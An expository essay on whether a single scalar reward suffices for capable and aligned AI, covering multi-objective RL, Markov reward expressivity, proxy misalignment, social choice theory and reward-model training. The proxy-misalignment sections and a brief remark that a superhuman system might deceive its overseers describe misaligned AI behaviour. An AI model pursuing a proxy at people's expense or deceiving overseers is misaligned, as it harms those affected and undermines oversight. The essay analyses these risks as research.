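Critics' best argument that a scalar reward limits capability is that goals can change. Suppose a delivery robot can take a route that needs 20 minutes and 5 units of energy, or one that needs 30 minutes and 2 units. If the penalty is one point per minute and one per unit of energy, the routes total 25 and 32 points, so the robot takes the faster one. If the energy penalty then rises to four points per unit, the totals become 40 and 38, and the slower route is better. A robot that has learned about time and energy separately can switch at once, while one that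 has seen only the totals has to learn again from new experience. But a robot could also learn to predict its energy use by observing its battery, without a separate reward for energy, so separate rewards are only one way to keep the details that let it switch.

Silver and colleagues prefer scalar reward partly because they see it as the general problem, whose solution they expect to cover special cases. Vamplew and colleagues answer that scalar reward is the special case, since a scalar is a vector with one entry. But an agent with a vector reward also needs a rule for combining the entries before it can act. The fair comparison is between a vector plus such a rule and a scalar that may depend on anything the agent has observed, and it is much less obvious which is more general.

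Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water, warmth and company, and even salt intake involves taste receptors, signals from the gut and detectors in the blood. They allow that a region at the front of the brain may represent value on something like a common scale, but point out that the relative values change, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a single reward can depend on the state of the body. A meal could earn five points when the animal is hungry and one when it is full.

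Vamplew and colleagues note that evolution optimises for a single objective, reproductive fitness, and produced animals with many drives. This example favours Silver and colleagues, but Vamplew and colleagues reply that an artificial agent would have to develop such an internal structure itself, and that engineers would find it more practical to supply one. They may be right, but their reply is about good engineering, while Silver and colleagues were asking whether a scalar reward is enough.

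### A policy that no weighted sum selects

A more technical objection concerns how a scalar reward combines objectives. Silver and colleagues mention weighted combinations, and Vamplew and colleagues reply that some good compromises do not score highest under any weights.

Suppose a robot waters a bed of tomatoes and a bed of beans. It can carry ten litres a day to either bed, but if it serves both, it loses time moving between them and delivers only four litres to each. Its three policies therefore return (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). No weighted sum of the two returns ranks the third policy highest. If the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, the third policy always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5.

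The convex hull of these points is the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around them on a graph. Maximizing a sum with positive weights always selects a point on the hull's upper-right edge, which here is the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The point (4, 4) lies below that line, in what Vamplew and colleagues call a concave region of the Pareto frontier.

Tossing a coin each morning to choose which bed to water would again beat (4, 4), giving each bed an average of five litres a day. Plants that can survive a few dry days would do well. The third policy is worth having only if each day's watering must be balanced, for example because seedlings die after one day without water.

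Maximising the smaller of the two amounts seems to capture the need for balance, but the result depends on whether the robot's designer averages over days before or after taking the smaller amount.

| Policy | Average litres (tomatoes, beans) | Sum of the averages | Smaller of the two averages | Average of each day's smaller amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes only | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Beans only | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
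| Both beds | (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Only the last column selects the policy that keeps the seedlings alive. That column has one number per policy, so a scalar can represent this goal. The difficulty is in giving the robot that number as reward while it works.

To see why, suppose that the robot carries just two litres, one at a time, and that switching beds carries no penalty. Let a be the reward for giving a litre to the tomatoes and b the reward for giving one to the beans. Giving each bed one litre must earn more than giving both litres to the tomatoes, so a + b > 2a, and therefore b > a. It must also earn more than giving both to the beans, so a + b > 2b, and therefore a > b. No two numbers satisfy both conditions, and discounting the reward for the second litre leads to the same contradiction. The value of a litre depends on where the previous one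 went, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that unless the state records it.

The solution is to add the day's running totals to the state. The robot can then receive a reward equal to the rise in the smaller total. It gets nothing for the first litre, and one point for the second if that litre goes to the other bed. By the end of the day, these rewards add up to the smaller total. Bowling and colleagues describe the general version, in which the reward at each step is the change in the utility of everything that has happened so far. They warn that this may require a complete memory of the past, which no real agent has, but the garden robot needs only the two running totals.

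No amount of memory helps with the fourth column, where the coin toss scores 5 although both of the policies it chooses between score 0. An expected utility is an average, so a gamble can never score higher than its best possible result. People sometimes have preferences like this. A parent with one sweet and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child. This is a real exception to the reward hypothesis, at least if the parent treats a child getting the sweet by a fair toss and getting it as a gift as the same outcome.

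### What a Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. They prove that for each definition there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples has the same structure as this case. A robot visits two rooms in turn and can sweep or mop each one. Its owner wants one room swept and the other mopped, and doesn't mind which is which. If "sweep, then mop" and "mop, then sweep" both earn the highest possible return, then sweeping and mopping must be equally good in each room, so the robot would do just as well by sweeping both. Again, to fix this, the robot only needs to remember what it did in the previous room.

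Abel and colleagues also found an efficient procedure that takes a task and a finite environment and either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting they tried, they found some sets that no reward could express, and these were more common when the acceptable policies differed widely from one another. The experiment shows that tasks no reward can express are common among the logically possible ones. It doesn't show that engineers will often meet them, because nobody knows how well random sets represent the tasks people want done.

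Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied rules that rank policies by their average returns on several objectives. They proved that a Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards also does. Apart from trivial cases, no Markov reward can therefore reproduce the ranking of a rule that gives one objective strict priority, maximises the smallest average return, or maximises one objective while keeping another above a threshold.

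The theorem requires the reward to put every policy in the right order, including the bad ones. A Markov reward can always make one particular policy rank first, as long as that policy is a fixed choice of action for each state. For example, the designer can give one point whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes. But as with the twitching creature's utility function, the designer has to know the behaviour in advance. Skalse and Abate ask for the whole order because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so it matters how the reward ranks the policies that training does find. This is a good reason to care about more than the best policy, though an engineer could tolerate mistakes in the order of policies that training will never reach.

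Skalse and Abate also tested whether a reward can make an agent cautious. Suppose one policy always returns 5, while another returns 11 or 0 with equal probability, for a higher average of 5.5. An agent that maximises the average square root of its return would choose the safe 5, because √5 is about 2.24 and the gamble's average square root is only about 1.66. But they proved that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable paths alike can differ only in their zero point and unit. No Markov reward can therefore produce a return equal to the square root of the original. The reward for a gain would have to depend on the total so far, since four points add 2 to the square root of a total of zero but only about 0.76 to the square root of a total of five.

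Silver and colleagues said that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities. This is false of Markov rewards in general, but true if the reward can depend on the agent's history. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached in only one way and therefore determines the whole path leading to it.

Their last group of tasks concerns what an agent could do. For example, an agent told to "always be able to return to the start" must keep a way back available, but it doesn't have to go back. In any one environment, the designer can find all the states with no way back and penalise them, but no single Markov reward works in every environment. A vector of ordinary rewards would not solve this by itself, because each would still depend only on what the agent does.

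Bowling and colleagues stated the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds for Markov rewards. An agent's preferences must satisfy the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) and a fifth about time. If t is a first step and A and B are two ways of continuing, the fifth condition requires that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

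where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. In other words, a first step may shrink the gap between two continuations, but it may not reverse the gap or create one where there was none. The two-litre robot breaks this condition. On its own, a litre for the tomatoes is as good as a litre for the beans, since either leaves one bed dry. After a litre for the tomatoes, a litre for the beans is better.

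The reward hypothesis is therefore true of some goals and false of others. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises that anyone who accepts it can encode only goals that exclude incomparable or incommensurable values. If a person really cannot rank law against music, their preferences fail the condition of completeness, and a longer memory will not help. But failures of the fifth condition are often an engineering problem that a better description of the state can solve.

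### Safety and separate scores

Vamplew and colleagues make separate arguments about safety and capability. In a later summary, *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2023), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues say that even if scalar rewards are enough for general intelligence, they are not enough for AI aligned with human interests.

"Scalar Reward Is Not Enough" likens the pebble collector in "Reward Is Enough" to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity and uses every available resource to make paperclips. Silver and colleagues present the pebble collector's growing abilities as good news and do not discuss the effects on people who need the beach. It is fair to criticise them for this omission, but an agent with separate rewards for pebbles and shells would be no safer. It would need a reward that reflects what happens to people, which a designer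 could include in a scalar.

Other parts of the argument do depend on keeping scores separate. An agent with a vector of scores can report which objectives it traded off and what it would have done under other weights, while an agent with only a total can report little more than that the total was highest. Vamplew and colleagues also describe a parrot loose in an automated factory. If the control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, it can recognise that the trade-off is new and ask a person or shut down. They recommend a cycle in which the system learns good policies for many possible trade-offs, an overseer picks one, and people review the results and adjust the choice.

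Developers can get part of this benefit more simply by recording the separate scores while training the agent on their total. This would help them diagnose a bad decision, but the agent still wouldn't have learned the alternative policies that an overseer might want to choose from. Vamplew and colleagues accept that none of this guarantees control of a superhuman system, which might deceive its overseers or act in ways too complicated for them to follow.

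### Attributes missing from the reward

The pebble collector's reward leaves out nearly everything people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such omissions do harm. In their model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources mean they can't all be high at once. A robot maximises a proxy, a stand-in for the person's utility that depends on only some of the attributes.

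Their example is a system that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of the four scores, whose squares may add up to at most 100. The designers can measure revenue and engagement most easily, so they train the system on those two. Suppose it starts with a ranking that is good for diversity and well-being.

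| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true utility rise together, as the system takes resources from attributes that already score highly and gives them to two neglected ones. After the midpoint, the same exchange lowers the true utility, but the proxy continues to rise. Anyone who checked the system only in the first half would conclude that the proxy worked.

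Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score better. The loss depends on how low the missing attributes can go. In the table they stop at zero, and the loss is moderate. The more alarming theorem, that the person's utility eventually falls below any given level, needs two further conditions. A missing attribute must be able to fall far enough, and changing the world too much in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, when raising each attribute brings steadily less benefit relative to the resources it takes.

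In this model, all the harm comes from leaving diversity and well-being out of the reward, although critics of scalar reward sometimes cite this kind of result. The true utility is also a single number, and a robot that maximised it would go to the midpoint and stay there. Separate scores for revenue and engagement would not have helped, because every point on their Pareto frontier has diversity and well-being at zero. If diversity is above its minimum, the robot can lower it to improve revenue without hurting engagement, so it has not yet reached the frontier.

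Even rough weights for the missing attributes would have prevented most of the loss in true utility. If the designers had included all four attributes but given revenue and engagement twice the weight of the other two, the system would have ended at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), with a true utility of 19.0 instead of 20.

But a sum can also fail when it includes every attribute that matters. Suppose that the four attributes share a budget of 20 points, and that the true utility is the sum of their square roots, so the first points spent on each matter most. The best division is five points each, for a utility of 8.9. If the proxy is a plain sum that gives revenue a weight of 1.01 and the others a weight of 1, the system will spend all 20 points on revenue. A one per cent difference in weights then cuts the utility in half, to 4.5. This happens because a plain sum lets gains in one attribute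 make up for any loss in another at a constant rate. A different scalar, the sum of square roots, would fix the problem.

Rewards can also go wrong by including too much, such as an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards something else. People make a similar mistake when they come to value money for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can stay at an instrumental goal or go on to a final goal worth a large reward M. The true reward for staying is −1, but the proxy reward is M/20. After reaching the final goal, the agent must wait a very long time before it can earn anything more, so staying has the higher average proxy reward. The agent therefore never goes on to the final goal, even though the proxy reward for reaching it is twenty times as large.

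Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The robot could leave every attribute outside the proxy at its present level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Or people could revise the proxy regularly, so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at that moment. They proved that combining the two leads to the best possible state under certain assumptions. Both are hard in practice, since a robot cannot easily protect attributes that nobody has listed, and people must be able to react before the robot changes the world too much. Neither remedy requires the robot to maximise more than one number at a time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places their paper among several that propose limiting the optimisation itself.

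### Limits and penalties

Some objectives seem unsuitable for trading off against others. Bao and colleagues distinguish trade-offs between objectives of similar standing from vetoes, in which safety, law or privacy overrides helpfulness. In their example, a hospital's compliance officer urgently wants a briefing for the board about a suspected leak of a spreadsheet. An assistant should not reveal patients' names, however helpful that would make the briefing. It should apply the privacy rules first, then find out whether the officer has authority to see the material and whether a leak has occurred, and only then offer something useful, such as a template with no personal data.

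They also cite a finding that about 40% of the code generated by GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, had exploitable vulnerabilities, and they blame a scalar trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. The finding does not establish that cause, because a model can also learn to write insecure code by imitating the code it is trained on, before it receives any reward.

The simplest alternative to a veto is a penalty. Suppose one answer scores 9 for helpfulness and commits one violation, while another scores 5 and commits none. If each violation subtracts three points, the first answer scores higher, 6 to 5. If it subtracts five, the second scores higher, 5 to 4. If helpfulness cannot exceed 10, a penalty of eleven points ensures that no gain in helpfulness can make up for a violation, like the weight of 11 on safety in the formula 11s + h. The penalty stops working as a veto if helpfulness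 has no maximum, or if violations come in degrees and a very small one subtracts very little.

If the watering robot's owner needs the beans to get at least four litres every day and otherwise wants as much water as possible for the tomatoes, the best policy is to water both beds. No weighted sum would select that policy, but it can still score highest under a single number if the robot earns one point for each litre on the tomatoes and loses more than 1.5 points for each litre the beans fall short of four. At a penalty of two points, watering only the tomatoes scores 10 − 8 = 2, watering only the beans scores 0, and watering both scores 4. Unlike a weight on beans, the penalty applies only below the four-litre limit, so a fifth litre for the beans earns nothing.

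Many training methods apply the limit to an average instead. If the beans must get four litres a day on average, the robot does best by watering only the tomatoes on 60% of days and only the beans on the rest. The tomatoes then average six litres, which is better than four, but the seedlings get no water and die.

Limits on averages also violate the independence condition, as Bowling and colleagues show with an abstract example. Here is a similar example with a taxi that must earn as much as it can while keeping its average safety margin at zero or above.

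| Option | Earnings | Safety margin | Earnings when parked half the time | Margin when parked half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful driving | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fast driving | 3 | −1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Parked | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the taxi is never parked, fast driving breaks the limit, so careful driving is better. But if the taxi spends half its time parked, both ways of driving meet the limit and fast driving earns more. The hours in the car park offset the dangerous ones. Bao and colleagues object to this kind of compensation in weighted sums, but it also occurs here with a limit. Anyone who wants a veto must therefore apply it to each trip or each answer. Since no trip is perfectly safe, they must also say how much risk is acceptable on each one.

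### How recent training methods combine scores

A common way to train a language model with a limit on average harm is to score helpfulness and harm separately, then subtract a multiple of the harm score from the helpfulness score. The training program raises the multiple when average harm is above the limit and lowers it when average harm is below. At any moment the model learns from one number, and the limit affects it only through changes in the multiple.

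Other methods try to improve several scores together. Suppose a model has two parameters. Its helpfulness rises most steeply in the direction (2, 1) and its safety in the direction (−1, 1). A small step along their sum, (1, 2), improves both. Later in training, the slope for helpfulness might be three times as steep, at (6, 3). The sum is then (5, 4), and a step in that direction reduces safety. If the program cuts the weight on helpfulness to a third, the sum is (1, 2) again, and a small step improves both. By recalculating the weights like this, a program can avoid lowering either score until it reaches one of the many possible compromises, where no small step improves both.

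Bao and colleagues list PAMA and HoE, both from 2025, among the methods that aim to cover a range of compromises. They want developers to judge these methods by how much of the Pareto frontier each one reaches rather than by a single preference score. An older method, rewarded soups, trains a separate model for each reward and blends the models' parameters, so people can set the proportions of the blend after training. Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also recommend vector rewards for cases where the people affected have conflicting values.

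In rubric-based training, which became common for language models in 2025, a second model checks an answer against each item in a list of criteria, and the training program usually combines the results into one score. For example, a rubric for a question about sudden chest pain might give 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 4 for explaining possible causes, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 3 for plain language. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance would get 10 of the 15 points, while one that only tells the user, in plain language, to call an ambulance would get 8. A model trained on these totals will learn to prefer the first answer, which is more dangerous.

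The designers could instead give zero to any answer that leaves out the ambulance, and the second answer would then win by 8 to 0. This rule also produces a single number, and it makes the advice a requirement. Early in training, however, if none of the model's answers mentions an ambulance, they all score zero, and the model gets no information about which came closest. Deducting eleven points would also make the second answer win, by 8 to −1, and would still distinguish between answers that fail to mention it.

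## One score for many people

A doctor and a patient might give different points to the items in a rubric about chest pain. A developer who wants one score per answer then has to combine different people's opinions as well as the points for the different items. Voters and economists faced this problem long before language models, and produced strong arguments for and against using a single scale for a whole society.

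### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose that three voters rank three options.

| Voter | Favourite | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. No scores can match the majority preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A.

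In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other rule could turn individual rankings into a social ranking. He set four conditions:

- The rule must produce a complete and transitive social ranking from any set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, society must prefer X to Y.
- The social order of X and Y may depend only on how each person ranks those two, and not on where anyone puts Z.
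- No single person's preferences may always decide the result.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four when there are at least three options. The full proof is fairly long, but a short one covers any rule that treats the three voters alike and the three options alike. Under the condition about Z, such a rule can rank X and Y only by how many voters prefer X to Y. In the table, every pair splits two to one. If the rule follows the majority, society's ranking is a cycle, and if it follows the minority, the ranking is the same cycle in reverse. So the rule must produce a tie whenever voters split two to one. Now suppose the voters' rankings are ACB, CAB and ABC. A and C split two to one, as do C and B, so both pairs tie. A and B must then tie too, even though all three voters prefer A to B.

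Arrow's theorem is only a limited objection to a single social number, because it covers rules that receive only rankings, and a ranking doesn't show whether voter 1 likes A slightly more than B or enormously more. Eckersley suggests that AI systems may escape the theorem, because its constraints include being unable to compare one person's preferences with another's and having to stop people from gaining by voting dishonestly. Only the first constraint is part of Arrow's theorem; Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a separate theorem about dishonest voting in the 1970s. A system that could measure the strength of everyone's preferences in the same units could add them up and never produce a cycle. But developers of language models mostly collect comparisons, which are close to the rankings that Arrow's rules receive.

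### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi published the best argument for a single social number in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences between lotteries meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and that society's preferences meet them too. He also assumed that society is indifferent whenever everyone is indifferent, and prefers whatever everyone prefers. It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from an arbitrary constant:

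W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

If two outcomes give every person the same utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so society is too. W can therefore depend only on people's utilities. Each person's utility for a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of their utilities for those outcomes, and society's utility for the toss is the average of the two values of W. So averaging everyone's utilities must also average W, and only weighted sums have this property.

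Other formulas can select an option that everyone likes less than an available alternative. Suppose Ann and Ben have utilities of 4 and 0 in outcome X, 0 and 4 in outcome Y, and 1.9 each in outcome Z. A coin toss between X and Y gives each of them an expected utility of 2, so both prefer it to Z. A planner who maximises the expected product of their utilities would still choose Z, because the product is 3.61 in Z and zero in both X and Y.

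Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights. Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so somebody still has to decide how much a gain for Ann counts against a loss for Ben. The theorem also requires complete preferences, and people who cannot rank law against music don't have them. It requires independence too, which a parent violates by preferring to toss a coin for a single sweet over giving it to one child.

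Amartya Sen objected that the theorem is about representing preferences and isn't directly about well-being. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility describes how someone chooses between gambles, and a cautious person's utility may rise more slowly than their well-being. If everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being, two people with well-being of 36 each have a total utility of 12, while two people with 100 and 0 have a total of 10. Harsanyi's sum is higher for the equal outcome, although that outcome contains less well-being (72 instead of 100). So the theorem doesn't establish classical utilitarianism, which adds up well-being itself. Harsanyi thought that the risks people will take for something show how much it matters to them, so he considered these utilities the right thing to add. Someone who disagrees can accept the mathematics and still deny that W measures a society's good.

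Sen also complained that sums ignore how utility is distributed. Suppose that a disabled person gets a utility of √x from an income of £x, and another person gets 2√y from an income of £y. A government dividing an income of £100 between them maximises the sum by giving the disabled person £20 and the other person £80. The disabled person, who gets less utility from any given income, also receives less income and ends up with a utility of 4.5, against 17.9 for the other person. Harsanyi's theorem allows a larger weight for the disabled person, and a weight four times the other person's would make their utilities equal. But the government would have to choose that weight on grounds of fairness, which the theorem does not cover.

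Another difficulty arises when a choice affects who will exist. Eckersley describes a proof by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that several plausible principles together lead to a cycle. Suppose ten people have a very high welfare of 100. Raising them to 101 and adding 990 people with lives just worth living, at a welfare of 1, doesn't seem to make things worse. Giving all 1,000 people a welfare of 3 then seems better, since it is more equal and raises the total. So 1,000 people at 3 are better than ten at 100. With larger numbers, the same steps make a vast population with lives barely worth living better than any population of very happy people. Many people find this conclusion impossible to accept.

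Eckersley proposes that an AI system leave some of these comparisons open instead of forcing them into a ranking. It would have to leave at least two in the cycle open, because if only one were open, transitivity would settle it from the others. Eckersley admits that the system would then have no ideal way to choose in such cases.

### National income and its alternatives

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services that a country produces in a period. It is a weighted sum with prices as the weights, so a pound spent on insulin and a pound spent on cigarettes count equally. GDP leaves out unpaid care for a relative, and it doesn't show who receives the income or whether the country used up its forests to earn it.

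The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* (2026) notes that Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of American national income, warned Congress in 1934 against inferring a nation's welfare from them. GDP nevertheless became a proxy for how well a society is doing, according to *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, commissioned by the UN Secretary-General. The report also says that growth has helped pay for schools and hospitals, and that nobody should abandon GDP. Like the mean annual temperature, GDP is useful for what it measures, but people often mistake it for a measure of something else.

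Sen's capability approach instead measures what people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished, moving about freely or taking part in public life. A person who fasts may eat as little as a person who starves, but the person fasting could have eaten. Two people with the same income can have very different capabilities if one of them needs a wheelchair in a city full of stairs. Sen declined to fix a list of capabilities or their weights, and thought that public discussion should settle them.

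Sen's approach helped inspire the Human Development Index, which the UN Development Programme launched in 1990. A country gets a score between 0 and 1 for each of health, education and income, and the index is the geometric mean of the three (the cube root of their product). Sen had doubts about reducing so much to one figure. By his account, the economist Mahbub ul Haq, who founded the index, persuaded him that only another single number could compete with GDP for attention.

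The geometric mean limits how far one score can make up for another. A country with scores of (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) has the same ordinary average as one with (0.7, 0.7, 0.7), but its geometric mean is only 0.62. The formula still contains an exchange rate between income and length of life. The health score rises in a straight line from a life expectancy of 20 years, and the income score rises with the logarithm of income per head, Y, from $100. A little calculus shows that, with a life expectancy of L, one more year of life raises the index by about as much as this increase in annual income per head:

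Y · ln(Y/100) / (L − 20)

In the index, an extra year of life is worth about $58 where income is $1,000 and life expectancy is 60, and about $5,200 where they are $50,000 and 80. The economist Martin Ravallion has criticised the index for valuing life so much less in poor countries. The gap is smaller as a share of income (about 6% and 10%), and a dollar matters more to a poor person. But most readers of the index don't know it contains such a rate, which seems a good reason to publish the three scores beside the total.

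A dashboard reports several indicators without adding them up, so it needs no exchange rate between them. The UN's expert group, appointed in May 2025, proposed one with 31 indicators in its final report a year later. The indicators cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet; current well-being; equity and inclusion; and sustainability. Nearly half come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so most countries already collect much of the data.

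The group also recommended a few headline indicators, because a long dashboard doesn't always help the public or senior officials, but it could not agree on a single headline index. Bizikova and Adhikari report that some writers think only a composite index can compete with GDP, while others think a single figure would defeat the purpose of moving beyond GDP. Bizikova and Adhikari add that governments may struggle to set priorities with 31 indicators. According to the United Nations (2026), in late June member states were still discussing the scope of their negotiations on the subject.

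Dashboards can lose information that a single number keeps. Suppose that in each of two countries half the people lack clean water and half lack schooling. In the first country the same people lack both, and in the second nobody lacks both. A dashboard of national averages would be identical for the two countries, but the share of people who lack both is 50% in the first and zero in the second. Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025), in *Beyond GDP*, treat well-being as having many dimensions but still recommend indices built by counting each person's deprivations. UN DESA's *Beyond GDP*, a summary of their work, says that these indices identify who is left behind and in what ways. The expert group's dashboard also has a place for overlapping deprivations. So the information an indicator loses depends on whether deprivations are combined for each person before national figures are calculated, as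 well as on how many figures it reports.

### The formula behind reward models

Developers who train a reward model on comparisons usually assume a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers y and z have rewards r(y) and r(z), the probability that a person prefers y is

P(y ≻ z) = e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(z))

The predicted probability that a person chooses one option over another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the first option's reward is one point higher, and 88% when it is two points higher. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible.

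The formula requires the answer that most people prefer in each pair to have the higher reward, so it cannot represent a cycle. For the three voters, the best fit gives every answer the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, although each pair splits two to one. The formula is restrictive even without a cycle. If people choose A over B by two to one and B over C by two to one, it implies that they choose A over C by exactly four to one.

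*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. Such proofs depend on how they model preferences and on how many answers people compare. With three options and rankings drawn at random, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9% as the number of voters grows. Real people's preferences are more alike than random ones, so cycles may be even rarer when there are few options. But language models can write countless answers to one question, which gives cycles far more chances to appear.

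A defender might also ask why a reward model should represent majority preferences at all, since no individual in the example has cyclic preferences and an average of people's utilities can't be cyclic. But the reward that training produces isn't such an average.

### Borda counts inside reward models

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who is judging. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs and a freely adjustable reward for each answer, the rewards rank answers by their Borda count. Under this voting rule, an option gets one point from a voter for every option that the voter ranks below it.

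Suppose that three people rank the answers A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Points from the three | Points from the two | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 | 2 × 2 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 | 2 × 1 | 2 |

B wins, although three of the five people prefer A to B. A reward model trained on all five people's comparisons also ranks B first, with best-fitting rewards of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

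| Pair | Share of people | Share predicted by the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The prediction is wrong for every pair, but the total for each answer is right. For example, A's two shares add up to 120% in both columns. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the totals always match. At the best fit, a small change in A's reward no longer improves the loss, which is true only when A's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Since a higher reward always means more predicted wins, the answer with the most wins gets the highest reward.

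B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say Borda counts favour broadly acceptable answers, and that critics think this gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) offers this as one reason chatbots can sound like "the safe average", even without special safety training.

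The influence of C is harder to defend. Nobody prefers it to B, so nobody would want a chatbot to give it when B is available. But if developers remove C from the comparisons, A beats B by three to two and gets the higher reward. This dependence violates Arrow's condition about Z. Everyone ranks C directly below B, so C could be a clumsy paraphrase of B, and an answer could win because the model happened to write two versions of it. Halpern and colleagues describe a proposal to give less weight to answers that resemble many others. It is guaranteed to work when people choose almost evenly between near-copies. That guarantee doesn't apply here because everyone prefers B to C, and B would still win narrowly even if A counted for as much as B and C together.

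A routine step in preparing the data can also change the winner. Some developers replace each set of votes on a pair with the majority's choice before they train the reward model. A then wins both of its comparisons, B wins one and C wins none, so A gets the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues identify this as another voting rule, the Copeland rule. The people and the Bradley–Terry formula are the same in both cases, so developers are choosing between voting rules when they decide whether to take this step, even if they regard it as cleaning up noise.

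People can also gain by giving false answers. If A's three supporters pretend to prefer C to B, the Borda scores become 6 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, so A wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) looks at rules that give nobody a reason to lie, such as random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person picked by lot, though few developers would want to train a product that way.

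Neither the Borda count nor a majority vote measures how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students with low incomes. If 80% of users lose one unit of utility from the information and 20% gain a hundred, mentioning the grant raises average utility by 19.2. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so training teaches the chatbot to do that. The researchers add that giving more influence to people with extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

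Combining judgements made under different instructions can have the same effect as combining judgements from different people. In a data set for training chatbots, some judges were asked to pick the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these judgements and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

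They then trained a version that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer, which can show when judges would disagree. Ranking answers by the score that only 1% of the estimated scores fall below cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. When they used the whole range without this caution, the rate was 32.1%, higher than for the ordinary reward. So the improvement came from reducing the range to one cautious score, which the extra information made possible.

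In practice, reward models cannot adjust each answer's reward independently, because the same parameters score every answer. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward computed as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank answer z above answer y even when everyone prefers y. A better fit on many other comparisons can outweigh the mistake on this one. The mistake comes from the restricted formula, since a single score without that restriction would never make it.

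### How far the average can fall short

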